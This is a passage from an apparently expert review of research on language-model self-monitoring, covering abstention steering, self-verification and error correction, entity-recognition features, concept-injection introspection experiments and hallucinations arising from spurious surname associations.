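The steering result is good evidence that the direction controls abstention, but weaker evidence that it represents confidence. Kumaran and colleagues ranked correct answers by the gap between the probability of the best option and the probability of abstaining, then built the vector by contrasting answers with wide gaps and answers with narrow ones. A vector built this way would change the abstention rate even if it represented only a general preference for answering.

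Their analysis of the mechanism has a similar problem. It attributes 67.1% of the steering effect to probability shifting from abstaining to the real options. But under greedy decoding, the model abstains when abstaining is the most probable option, so this shift is almost the same thing as the outcome it is supposed to explain.

The experiment also does not show whether the signal stored after an answer governs abstention. It steered a token before the answer, and in the earlier study, steering at the corresponding token had not affected stated confidence. The tasks differ, though, because a multiple-choice question lets the model compare the options before it answers. The closest link between the two signals is a correlation. In all four models, the confidence stated after the first-round answer helped predict abstention even when the researchers accounted for the probability of that answer,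 although stated confidence predicted correctness less well than that probability did.

Kumaran and colleagues also told the models to abstain whenever their confidence fell below a threshold, which they varied from 0 to 100%. For GPT-4o, the threshold at which it abstained half the time was approximately

$$T_{50} = 1.80\,C - 97.6$$

where *C* is its confidence in percent. A calibrated model that followed the instruction would have *T*₅₀ equal to *C*. At 80% confidence, GPT-4o instead abstained half the time when the stated threshold was only about 46%. Its decisions depended on both its confidence and the instruction, but with a strong bias towards abstaining. Gemma rarely abstained under the same instruction, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstentions at a threshold of 100%.

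### Finding and correcting wrong answers

In theory, a model with a second-order signal could not only abstain but also reject an answer it had just given and replace it with a better one. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran and colleagues tested this with Gemma 3 27B on 7,227 TriviaQA questions. The model gave a short answer and rated its confidence. In a new prompt, it saw the question and its answer and replied "Y" or "N" to indicate whether the answer was correct. It then saw this verdict and gave a second answer.

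Gemma endorsed 98% of its right answers but also 68% of its wrong ones. Its *d'* was 1.67, and its criterion of −1.34 shows a strong bias towards "Y". Of every 1,000 answers, 755 were right and 245 wrong. Gemma rejected about 78 of the wrong answers and 15 of the right ones, so about five in six rejections were justified. Endorsements were slightly less reliable, since about 18% of the endorsed answers were wrong.

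Accuracy rose from 75.5% on the first attempt to 79.2% on the second. In the experiments of Huang and colleagues, by contrast, reviewing an answer usually made it worse. However, the first prompt told the model not to reason, while the second answers often included some reasoning. GPT-4o marked both sets of answers, and its marks agreed with exact text matching on 93.2% of first answers but only 83.8% of second ones. Some of the gain of 3.7 percentage points may therefore have come from extra reasoning or more lenient marking.

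Kumaran and colleagues then tested which signals predicted the verdict and whether a correction succeeded. They trained probes on the hidden state at the line break after the answer, taken during verification. The table gives AUROCs for wrong first answers only. The last column covers the 856 cases where the model changed its answer.

| Signal | Predicting whether the model endorses its wrong answer | Predicting whether the new answer is right |
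|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the answer | 0.481 | 0.518 |
| Stated confidence | 0.737 | 0.524 |
| Strength of the verdict | – | 0.531 |
| Probe after the answer | 0.958 | 0.614 |

An appendix to the paper gives 0.530 and 0.703 for the first two figures in the middle column, which leaves the order unchanged.

The 0.958 measures how well the probe predicts which wrong answers the model will endorse. It doesn't measure how well the probe finds errors, because every answer in that comparison is wrong. Across all answers, the probe's score had a correlation of 0.91 with the strength of the verdict but only 0.46 with whether the answer was right. A monitor based on this probe would therefore share the weakness of Lu's probes and miss most of the errors that the model endorses.

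The probe uses a hidden state from before the request for a verdict, so the high figure does show that the model has largely formed its verdict by then. Kumaran and colleagues also argue that the results rule out a first-order account, in which the verdict would follow the log-probability. The results show that something else influences the verdict, but not that this influence makes the verdict more accurate. Stated confidence predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.74, slightly below the log-probability's 0.76.

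Corrections are a better test because they depend on the truth. Gemma changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected and 27% of those it had endorsed. In each group, about a third of the new answers were right. None of the model's outputs predicted which ones would be right, and the probe predicted this only weakly (AUROC 0.614).

The researchers repeated the study on MNLI, a task in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On the one subset of items they analysed, the correction probe reached 0.862. But probes trained on one task did not predict corrections on the other (AUROCs of 0.547 and 0.477), so whatever they detected was specific to the task.

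### Testing answers the model did not give

Kumaran and colleagues also had Gemma verify wrong answers written by GPT-4o. For each of 1,929 questions, GPT-4o wrote a plausible wrong answer, an obviously wrong one on a related topic, and one from an unrelated field. The prompt called each one "the candidate's answer".

| Wrong answer | Share endorsed | *d'* |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma's own | 59% | 1.78 |
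| Plausible | 31% | 2.57 |
| Obviously wrong | 11% | 3.07 |
| Unrelated | 2% | 5.08 |

The model's judgment clearly depends on how well the answer fits the question, and it works on answers the model didn't produce. The comparison doesn't show that Gemma favours its own answers, because Gemma's errors all come from questions it got wrong, while GPT-4o's wrong answers covered all the questions, including the majority that Gemma answered correctly. A fair comparison would use only questions Gemma got wrong, or adjust for the difficulty of each error, as Jin and colleagues did with medical images.

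The same difference affects the results on correction. When Gemma replaced one of GPT-4o's wrong answers, the new answer was right 83% to 89% of the time, and the probe predicted success with AUROCs of 0.813 to 0.859. In most of these cases, Gemma only had to repeat its earlier answer. The probe may therefore have measured whether Gemma knew the answer, which is easier than predicting whether it could recover from its own mistake.

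### Restoring the ability to detect errors

To test whether the hidden state after the answer affects the verdict, Kumaran and colleagues damaged the answer tokens in 1,000 verification prompts. Gemma's *d'* fell from 1.17 to 0.09, so it could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Restoring the line break's hidden state at layer 30 raised *d'* to 0.89, which recovered about 74% of the loss:

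$$\frac{0.89 - 0.09}{1.17 - 0.09} \approx 0.74$$

Restoring the last token of the answer at layer 15 or the last token of the prompt at layer 35 recovered nearly all of the effect. Restoring two tokens shortly after the line break recovered nothing, so the verdict did not depend on their hidden states, even though probes could predict it from them.

This is stronger evidence than the probe's 0.958, because *d'* compares the verdicts with the truth. When the researchers restored a single hidden state after the answer, the model used the information in it to separate many right answers from wrong ones. However, the state may have mainly identified the answer, which the model then evaluated in later layers. The swaps in the study of stated confidence addressed this possibility for ratings, but the researchers report no equivalent experiment for verdicts.

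The line break's state was sufficient but not necessary. Ablating it alone changed *d'* by at most 0.062 at any layer. Ablating the last answer token reduced *d'* to −0.21 at layer 22, but this token also carries the answer itself, so the drop doesn't isolate the effect of removing an evaluation. At layer 27, *d'* was 0.82 after ablating the answer token and 0.31 after ablating both tokens. The two tokens seem to hold overlapping information, which would explain why ablating the line break alone had little effect.

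Qwen 2.5 7B showed the same pattern on 3,500 questions. Its accuracy rose from 58.5% to 63.2%, and it endorsed 95.0% of its right answers and 50.4% of its wrong ones. Among wrong answers, a probe after the answer predicted the verdict with an AUROC of 0.917 and successful corrections with an AUROC of 0.679. Damaging the answer reduced *d'* only from 1.44 to 0.83, probably because the question alone still indicated how likely the model was to be right. Restoring the line break's state recovered about 70% of the difference, and ablating that state alone again had little effect.

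### Recognising a name

A model can also avoid making up some answers by first recognising that it knows nothing about the subject. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for a signal of this recognition in Gemma 2 models of 2 and 9 billion parameters and in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

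They searched the hidden states with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Ideally, each direction has a recognisable meaning. In the middle layers, they found one direction that was active mainly on known names and another mainly on unknown ones, across all four kinds of subject. The unknown-name direction was active on an invented player, Wilson Brown, and on the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

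Adding the unknown-name direction made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B decline nearly every question in a sample of 100 about unknown names, and could also make it decline a question about a famous player. Changing the model's weights so that no layer could write to this direction made refusals much rarer. Adding the known-name direction reduced refusals only slightly overall, but it led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown, whom it otherwise declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in the two larger models. The added steering vectors were about twice as long as the hidden states, so the change to the weights is better evidence of what the model normally does.

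Ferrando and colleagues found the directions with autoencoders trained on the base model. Assistant training therefore seems to have linked refusal to an existing recognition signal. In Gemma 2 2B, the unknown-name direction also reduced attention to the name in later parts of the network, including parts that normally retrieve facts about it.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declines to answer by default, but recognising a name suppresses the refusal. If the model recognises a name but doesn't know the requested fact, the refusal stays suppressed and the model invents an answer. This could happen, for example, when a user asks for the unpublished birthday of a scientist whose name appears on many papers.

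Gemma's replies didn't reflect this signal well. When Ferrando and colleagues asked the 2-billion-parameter model whether it was sure it knew a name, it leaned towards "Yes" even for unknown names. Steering with the recognition directions changed this tendency only slightly.

Subject recognition also can't detect wrong answers about familiar subjects. To find a signal that could, the researchers looked for directions that separated right from wrong answers when the model had not declined. In Gemma 2B, an earlier chat model, the best direction had an AUROC of 0.732 just before the answer. It was also active on news reports of undisclosed information, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation, so it may represent the general idea of something being unknown.

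### Checking sums by matching digits

A model can use an internal check that is only loosely related to whether the answer is right. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) studied four models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3.2 and Phi-3 families. The models judged short solutions to word problems, such as "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples." The researchers used an approximate form of patching to identify the parts of each network that most affected the verdict.

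Some of them were attention heads that responded when the digits of the calculated result matched those of the final answer. Bertolazzi and colleagues call these consistency heads. This kind of check catches the error above because 16 and 13 differ, but it should miss the error when it appears twice, as in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples."

All four models had great difficulty with repeated errors. Qwen2.5 1.5B correctly judged both the wrong solution and its error-free counterpart in only about 12% of pairs, compared with about 60% when the error appeared once. Yet every model gave the right sum whenever the researchers asked for it. Replacing the outputs of six consistency heads with those from a prompt where the digits differed made Qwen much more likely to reject the repeated error.

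The models had the right sum too late in the network to use it for the check. Probes could read the sum only from the higher layers, while the consistency heads were in the lower to middle ones. Bertolazzi and colleagues therefore took Qwen's hidden state from layer 22 at the first digit of the stated result and added it to layer 1 at the second digit. This raised accuracy on repeated errors by about 81 percentage points, with little loss on errors that appeared once.

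The order of the layers matters less if a model writes the calculation out again, because later tokens can use the written result. The experiment also used small models, additions of two single-digit numbers and errors the researchers inserted. It still shows how a model can compute the right answer yet approve a wrong one because its check uses different information.

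## Concept injection and the dispute over introspection

Gemma 3 27B stores an evaluation of an answer and uses it later, but another reader could make a similar evaluation from the question and answer alone. To test for privileged access, researchers have to change something inside a model that the text doesn't reveal, then ask the model about it. In concept injection, they add a vector for a concept such as bread to the model's hidden states and leave bread out of the prompt. If the model reports an unexpected thought about bread, the information must have come from its own processing.

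Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tried concept injection on Anthropic's Claude models. Lindsey calls a model's report introspective if it is accurate, would change if the internal state changed, and does not depend on the model reading its own earlier output. The model must also represent the fact that it is in that state. A model pushed towards the word "love" and asked what it is thinking about might reply "I am thinking about love" only because the push changed the last word of a stock phrase. Lindsey did not test for this representation directly, but made it harder for a model to succeed without it by first asking whether the model had detected anything at all.

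### How the test works

To make a vector for "bread", Lindsey prompted the model with "Tell me about bread" and recorded the hidden state at one layer, at the last token before the reply. Lindsey then subtracted the average hidden state for 100 other words, which left the part specific to bread, and steered the model by adding this vector at the same layer to every token from just before the test question to the end of the reply.

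The prompt introduced the user as a researcher who could inject "thoughts" into the model's mind and would do so on half of the trials. It then asked whether the model detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. Claude Sonnet 4 graded the replies. A trial counted as a success only if the model claimed to detect something before it named the concept, and then named it correctly. The order matters because injecting the concept of bread, for example, makes a model more likely to mention bread, and a model that had already written the word could infer the injection from its own text.

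Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, did best. They succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, they reported no injected thoughts. That result is still compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 3%. At that rate, most alarms would be false if altered states were rare.

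Several controls address simpler explanations. The injections did not make the model answer "yes" more often to 20 questions whose answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Opus 4.1 also still detected 18% of injections when the prompt invited it to discuss a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, which let it talk about an injected concept such as bread without claiming to detect a thought. Random vectors had to be larger to have any effect, and even then the model detected only 9 of 100.

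The explanation in the prompt made a large difference. When Lindsey only asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but just two of 50 replies suggested that the model had recognised an injection. Even a successful trial can confirm only that the model detected something and named it correctly. When Lindsey injected a vector for text in capital letters, Opus 4.1 correctly linked the thought to loudness or shouting. It also described the thought as "overly intense", a detail it may have made up.

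### Disowning a word

Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to testing whether a model notices an unintended output. The model read a sentence, such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall", and had to give the word that came to mind. Lindsey replaced its reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked the model whether that word was intended or an accident. The models usually answered that it was an accident.

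Lindsey then repeated the test while adding the vector for bread at the tokens of the sentence, before the reply. Opus 4 and 4.1 called the word an accident less often than they did with no injection or with an unrelated concept injected, and Opus 4.1 sometimes invented a reason for having thought of it. Injecting the same vector later, at the question of whether the word was an accident, had no similar effect. The answer therefore depended on hidden states from before the word appeared, not only on how odd the word looked next to the sentence.

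Lindsey interprets this as the model comparing the word with what it had been about to say. A weaker reading also fits, because the injection changed the hidden states of the sentence itself. A model that worked out afresh which word the sentence suggests might also arrive at "bread". To check whether the injection had simply overwritten the sentence, Lindsey measured whether the model could still copy it out, but accepts that the model may draw on anything between the raw text and a finished plan. The effect was strongest slightly past the middle of the network. Injecting at the layer that worked best for detecting thoughts had no effect on this task, so the two abilities probably use different mechanisms.

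Either kind of check could catch a word that someone else had inserted or an unlikely token that random sampling had picked. It would miss many hallucinations, because an invented birthday is often the date the model was already about to write.

### Stronger effects in open models

Researchers outside Anthropic can't alter the hidden states of Claude models, so most later work uses open models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which Lindsey co-wrote, mainly studies Gemma 3 27B with 500 concepts. At a moderate injection strength, the model detected 10.8% of injections with no false alarms. When the researchers removed its refusal direction, a direction in the hidden states that contributes to declining requests, detection rose to 63.8% and false alarms to 7.3%. The share of injections that the model both detected and named correctly rose from 4.6%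 to 24.1%.

Macar and colleagues suggest that training a model to refuse also teaches it to deny having thoughts, which suppresses true reports. Signal detection theory supports this reading. A hit rate of 63.8% with 7.3% false alarms gives a sensitivity (*d'*) of about 1.8. With the same *d'* and a stricter criterion, a model that detected 10.8% of injections would raise false alarms on about 0.1% of normal trials, which would look like zero in a small sample. Removing the refusal direction may therefore have made the model more likely to report a signal without making the signal clearer.

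Macar and colleagues also traced part of the mechanism. Some features in the layers just after the injection respond to many kinds of disturbance, and they suppress later features that otherwise promote the answer "No". The researchers also took pairs of concepts that the model detected fairly often and injected the difference between their vectors, then the same difference reversed. In 23.3% of pairs, the model detected the injection in both directions. A single direction that pushes the model towards "Yes" could not explain the whole effect, because reversing it should favour "No".

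The ability depended on the model's training. The base version of Gemma claimed to detect an injection on about 40% of trials, whether or not there was one. OLMo 3.1 32B's developers published a version from each stage of its training. Training on good replies alone did not produce the ability there. The model first distinguished trials with an injection from trials without one after direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of replies with one marked as better.

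In these experiments, the injected vector is still acting on the model when it answers. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) avoided this by injecting a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed an opening exchange, then asking about the injection after switching it off. The model could get information about the injection only from what it had stored at the earlier tokens.

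With a plain prompt, the injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt included a document on how a model might access its earlier states and the abstract of Lindsey's paper, the injection raised it from 0.8% to 39.9%. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also used the logit lens, which converts the hidden state at an intermediate layer into token probabilities as if that layer were the last. After an injection, the probability of "yes" approached 100% around layer 60 of 64, then dropped sharply in the final layers.

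However, the informative document was not essential. Accuracy was 84% with meaningless filler text and a vague question about whether some concept seemed salient. With the document, accuracy was 70% when the prompt correctly described the injection and 84% when it falsely claimed that researchers had retrained the model's weights. In Llama 3.3 70B, adding the document lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

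Such sensitivity to wording makes a "yes" hard to interpret. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, injection hardly affected answers to obvious factual questions, but it shifted answers to questions the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 percentage points. In several conditions, this shift was larger than the shift for the question about injection.

### A shift towards "yes"

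Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, found that a general shift towards "yes" explained all of Llama 3.1 8B's apparent detection of injected concepts. They measured how far each injection moved the model's answer from "NO" towards "YES". By this measure, the model detected the strongest injections at the first layer with 97.3% accuracy. But the injections also moved its answers to control questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater. The log-odds of "YES" rose by 3.19 for the question about injection and by 3.22 for the control questions, and the two changes matched almost perfectly at every layer and strength.

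An increase of 3.19 multiplies the odds of "YES" by about 24, but the model had leaned so strongly towards "NO" that it would still have answered "NO" on average. This explanation shows how a small model can appear to pass the test, but it does not extend to Opus 4.1, where the same kind of control showed no shift.

Hahami and colleagues then asked questions that Llama couldn't answer correctly just by shifting towards "YES". They injected a vector into one of ten sentences and asked Llama which sentence it was. Llama chose correctly up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. It could also tell which of two sentences had received the stronger injection, with up to 83% accuracy. It could do both only when the vector was injected in the early layers.

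A yes-or-no test can hide a model's real sensitivity if its threshold for answering yes is poorly placed. Choosing among ten sentences avoids this problem because the model only has to find the one with the strongest signal. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) tested how demanding that choice is. The researchers used nine sentences and altered one of them at the first layer of OLMo 3 32B, with a vector four times as long as a typical hidden state. They compared the model's answers with those of a linear probe that read a hidden state at the last token of the prompt.

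| Stage of training | Probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.2% | – |
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Guessing would give 11.1%. Even a network with random weights carries a trace of the altered sentence forward to later tokens. A little training makes this trace easy for a probe to read, but the model learns to report it much later in training. Rubin and colleagues conclude that a model can succeed at this task without any general ability to inspect its internal computation, because the answer is so readily available. Their base model could report the location without any training as an assistant, whereas the base models Macar and colleagues tested could not answer the yes-or-no question. The reports were also fragile, as the released model's accuracy fell to 37.7% when the injection moved from the first layer to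 layer 6.

### Detection without identification

A model might detect that something has changed without being able to tell what. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the original test with 821 concepts on two much larger open models, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Among coherent replies, Qwen detected up to 53.9% of injections, depending on the layer, but named the right concept in no more than 13.9% at any layer. For Llama, the maximums were 31.7% and 12.9%. Neither model raised a false alarm, but Qwen had only 30 control trials and Llama only 50.

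When Qwen named a wrong concept, it chose "apple" 74.8% of the time. Both models' wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things. With partial access to the content of an injection, the models would probably have guessed concepts related to the injected one instead. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect an anomaly without access to its content. On this view, they name the right concept only because the injection makes them more likely to talk about it.

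To separate detecting an injection from identifying the concept, the researchers replaced the "Ok." in the model's earlier reply with the concept they were about to inject. This improved identification more than detection at every layer. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues had reported better identification when the model could choose from a list of nine concepts. With their best prompt, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B picked "programming" in 99.9% of the trials where it was injected and "death" in 89%, but it never identified cats or bread. Lederman and Mahowald object that this method doesn't clearly show whether the model recognises the concept or the injection simply makes the concept's name more probable.

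Their other controls revealed a bias in Qwen's answers. When they asked whether the researcher had injected a thought into a different model, injections at many layers made Qwen answer "yes" as often as it did about itself. Even at a layer and strength where this problem was small, Qwen said in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported its own injections more often than either of these, so some of the effect remained. But a study whose only controls were simple factual questions, such as ones about breathing underwater, would have overestimated the effect.

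### A null result in smaller models

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) tested eight open models of 0.5 to 15 billion parameters and found no ability to report internal changes. Ferrara set parts of the computation to zero, rescaled them, added noise or replaced them with values from elsewhere, rather than adding concepts. Ferrara paired each altered run with a matching unaltered one. Across 11,216 pairs, the models' reports separated the two with an AUROC of 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance.

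The hidden states did contain information about the alterations, since linear probes detected them with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy in the two models that Ferrara studied most closely. Ferrara also trained a version of Qwen2.5 7B to report interventions. It classified all 100 altered runs and all 100 unaltered ones correctly, which shows that the test could detect accurate reporting. The ordinary version of Qwen gave the same yes-or-no answer every time, but it stated lower confidence after an alteration. That confidence separated altered from unaltered runs with an AUROC of 0.647.

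Although the study covered eight models, its null result is narrow. The 11,216 pairs come from two models of about 7 billion parameters, and the comparison of all eight used only two questions from each of 12 benchmarks. A model that always gives the same answer also has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, whatever it computes internally. The conflict with the results on Claude is limited, because Ferrara's models were smaller and the alterations did not represent a concept that a model could name.

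### Two conditions for introspection

The experiments described so far don't settle what a successful report would prove. *Privileged self-access matters for introspection in AI* (Song et al., 2025) proposes that a process counts as introspection only if it reveals a model's internal states more reliably than any method that needs the same or less computation and is available to an outsider without special knowledge. By this criterion, a model that gives three different dates for the same birthday and infers that it was guessing is not introspecting, because an outsider could infer the same thing from those answers.

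Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The first is privileged access, which they take to mean that the report depends on internal states in a way no one could predict from the input alone. The second is second-order computation, which means that the report comes from a representation about the model's own states, for example that it guessed an answer. Fleming and Daw's second-order model is less strict, requiring only a partly independent evaluation of the answer.

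They argue that privileged access isn't enough for introspection, because everything a language model does uses hidden states. A model uses them even to classify the sentiment of a review, which nobody calls introspection. They also imagine a rule that outputs "my activations were altered" whenever a hidden state exceeds a certain length. The rule could detect injections reliably without representing anything about the model's processing.

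#### Predicting labels from hidden states

Singh and colleagues checked two studies that had reported success for evidence of privileged access. In one, Ji-An and colleagues (2025) showed Llama 3.1 8B a series of sentences, each with a label computed from the model's own hidden states, and asked it to predict the labels of new sentences. The sentences described everyday acts, some of them wrong, such as telling a crying baby that you hate her. One set of labels came from a probe trained to separate right acts from wrong ones, so a model could predict those labels well just by judging the acts.

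Singh and colleagues shuffled the moral labels before training the probe. The new probe still computed a label from each hidden state, but the label no longer matched the moral content of the sentence. The model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always choosing the more common label. This drop could also happen if the model had some access to its hidden states but could not read an arbitrary direction in them.

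A different control avoids that problem. Ji-An and colleagues also made labels from principal components, the directions along which the hidden states varied most. Singh and colleagues trained a probe to predict these labels from the input embeddings, which represent each token before the network processes it in context. The probe matched or outperformed the model, so a model could succeed without access to its later hidden states.

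Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, chose a quantity that seems harder to guess from the text. They asked factual questions after a false claim, such as "According to Encyclopedia Britannica, the capital of France is New York." They saved the hidden states from the model's reasoning, inserted each one into a neutral prompt and checked whether the model then wrote about Paris or New York. The dominance of a belief *b* is the share of hidden states from which the model produced it:

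$$\mathrm{BD}(b) = \frac{1}{N L}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\psi(h_i^{\ell}, b)$$

Here *N* is the number of tokens, *L* is the number of layers, and ψ is 1 if the hidden state yields *b* and 0 otherwise. The researchers sorted the scores into low, middle and high. They showed the model 30 labelled examples and asked it to predict the label for new questions. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

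Singh and colleagues trained a probe on the same labels but gave it only the embeddings of two names from the prompt: the subject of the question and the false answer.

| Model and belief | Model's accuracy | Probe's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, true answer | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3 70B, false answer | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Gemma 3 27B, true answer | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 3 27B, false answer | 0.42 | 0.50 |

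The table shows that two names contain enough information for the probe to match the models' accuracy. The probe learned from 450 questions and the models from 30 examples, so the comparison doesn't establish which is better at the task. Singh and colleagues suspect that the probe detects how common the names are, because models recall facts about common names more reliably.

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also compared self-prediction with cross-model prediction. Gemma and Llama each predicted their own labels and the other model's on 356 questions where the two models' belief dominance differed. Each model predicted its own labels better, and a cue that worked equally well for both models could not explain this. Song and colleagues had already suggested that similarity could explain such results, because they found that models are better at predicting other models that resemble them, and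 every model resembles itself most closely. The choice of questions may also have contributed, because Gemma's scores were extreme on all 356 and Llama's were not. A general habit of giving extreme or moderate labels could therefore have helped each model predict its own.

In a further test, the researchers injected the false answer into Gemma's hidden states while it read the question. Gemma then predicted high dominance for that answer in 47% of cases, up from 17%. Injecting an unrelated belief had little effect. Singh and colleagues reply that the model could be estimating dominance from the two names, as their probe does, and that the injection changed its representation of one of them. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues agree that confirming a second-order mechanism would require tracing it inside the network.

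#### Mistaking prompts for injections

Concept injection satisfies the privileged access condition by design, so Singh and colleagues focused on what the reports represent. In the original test, "something is unusual" and "someone has altered my hidden states" are true on the same trials. To separate the two claims, they added trials with no injection, in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept with lines such as "You can't stop thinking about apple."

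When the only options were to report an injection or nothing, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern, but they also classified many of the obsessive prompts as injections. Gemma 3 27B reported an injection on 48.5% of the obsessive prompts, only 10.9% of real injections, and no normal trials.

The researchers then added prompt manipulation as a third option. With one of the two wordings they tried, Llama 3.1 70B gave these answers:

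| What happened | "Nothing" | "Injection" | "Manipulated prompt" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injection | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Manipulated prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

Llama's answers attributed 37.6% of real injections to the prompt, a larger share than for the manipulated prompts themselves. Yet the table shows a weak ability to tell the two apart. When the answers reported something unusual, they attributed 52% of real injections to injection, compared with 38% of manipulated prompts. Results for real injections varied widely between concepts.

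Singh and colleagues conclude that a general sensitivity to irregularity can explain these reports. They do not claim that the models lack introspection, and they acknowledge that a genuine monitor might detect an unusual state without identifying its source. Passing their test would not prove introspection either, because a model could learn to recognise the typical effects of an injection without representing its own states. They would give more weight to an internal signal that responds to many kinds of abnormal processing, that the model uses to hedge or change course, and that researchers can separate from simple cues such as the length of a hidden state. They cite Macar and colleagues' work as a first step in this direction.

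### From planted concepts to ordinary errors

An injected concept does not fit the context, so a model can in principle detect it by comparing its hidden states with those the context would normally produce. Many errors involve no such mismatch. A model that answers "France" when asked "Where is Paris undefined?" is following a pattern learned in training, and one that repeats a common misconception is reproducing what was in its training data. There is no obvious reason why an anomaly detector would flag either error.

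Invented details are a more promising case, because a model's hidden states often indicate when it is guessing. The mechanism that lets a model report an injected concept might also respond to these signs of guessing, but measuring how often models detect injections can't establish this. One could test it by measuring whether the features Macar and colleagues identified are more active before invented names and dates than before correct ones, and whether suppressing those features makes the model less likely to say it is unsure.

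Whether a model can tell an injection from a strange prompt matters less for catching errors. A warning about any irregularity would be useful if it raised few false alarms and tended to accompany wrong answers. The injection studies measure false alarms on normal trials, but in those trials the model is asked only about injected thoughts, so the studies provide no evidence about how often such a warning would accompany a wrong answer.

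## Hallucinations caused by spurious associations

A model that has no information about a person can still make a reasonable guess. Surnames ending in "kov" often go with Russian birthplaces, so a model asked where an unfamiliar Volkov was born may name a Russian city, and it will often be right. Wrong guesses come from the same process as right ones, so a probe may find nothing unusual in the hidden states. One research group tested this by building such patterns into the training data of small models, and another sorted the errors of existing models by how they arose.

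### Guessing a birthplace from a surname

In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) generated profiles of 20,000 people, each with a first name, a middle name, a surname and six attributes, such as birthplace, university and employer. They linked each surname to a particular value of an attribute. A person received that value with probability ρ, and otherwise a value picked at random from the full list. The surname therefore carries no information about the attribute at ρ = 0 and completely determines it at ρ = 1.

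Suppose ρ is 0.9, there are 100 possible cities, and a model that has learned the pattern has to name the birthplaces of 1,000 people it has never read about. Its best guess is always the city linked to the surname. With *K* cities, the chance that this guess is right is

$$\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K} = 0.9 + \frac{0.1}{100} = 0.901$$

The second term accounts for random picks that happen to land on the surname's city. About 901 guesses will be right and 99 wrong, and a calibrated model is 90.1% confident in every one. Its calibration error is zero and its AUROC is 0.5, the same as for the imaginary model Flat. A probe can't improve on this, because nothing the model has learned distinguishes the 99 exceptions from everyone else. Declining to answer would avoid 99 errors but lose 901 right answers.

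At ρ = 0, the same model would get about 990 of the 1,000 birthplaces wrong, but its confidence in each guess would be only 1%, so a simple confidence threshold would flag every error. A stronger association makes errors less frequent but harder to detect.

### Detection as the association grows stronger

Wang and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on 10,000 of the people, with 50 differently worded passages about each. They then asked the models for the birthplaces of 2,000 of these people, and of invented people who differed from them only in middle name. A detector had to tell from the model's response which people were invented. The detectors they tested were perplexity (which rises as the average log-probability of the tokens falls), two measures of entropy, a score computed from the attention heads, and a linear probe on the hidden states.

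Some of these detectors worked well at ρ = 0, but their AUROC fell as ρ rose, and most of them were of little use at ρ = 0.9. Wang and colleagues saw the same decline when they trained an existing model, SmolLM2-1.7B, on the profiles and tested it with random new people instead of near-copies of real names, so the near-copies don't explain it. They also linked the wording of a question to the attribute it asked about, much as Shaib and colleagues had linked grammar to subject area. Perplexity separated the two groups almost perfectly without that link, but its performance collapsed when the link was strong.

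The test measures whether detectors can tell recall from guesswork, which is narrower than the word "hallucination" suggests. The invented people have no birthplace, so every answer about them counts as a hallucination, however sensible the guess. The detectors lost the ability to make this distinction, which is useful but isn't the same as finding errors. In the example with 1,000 unseen people, a perfect detector of guesswork would flag all 1,000 answers, even though 901 of them would be right.

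### Training a model to refuse

If a model can't detect when it is guessing, training it to answer "I don't know" should also work badly. Wang and colleagues added questions about unseen people to the training data, with "I don't know" as the correct reply, and tested the models on 5,000 known and 5,000 unknown people. As ρ rose, the models refused fewer questions about unknown people and correctly answered fewer questions about known people.

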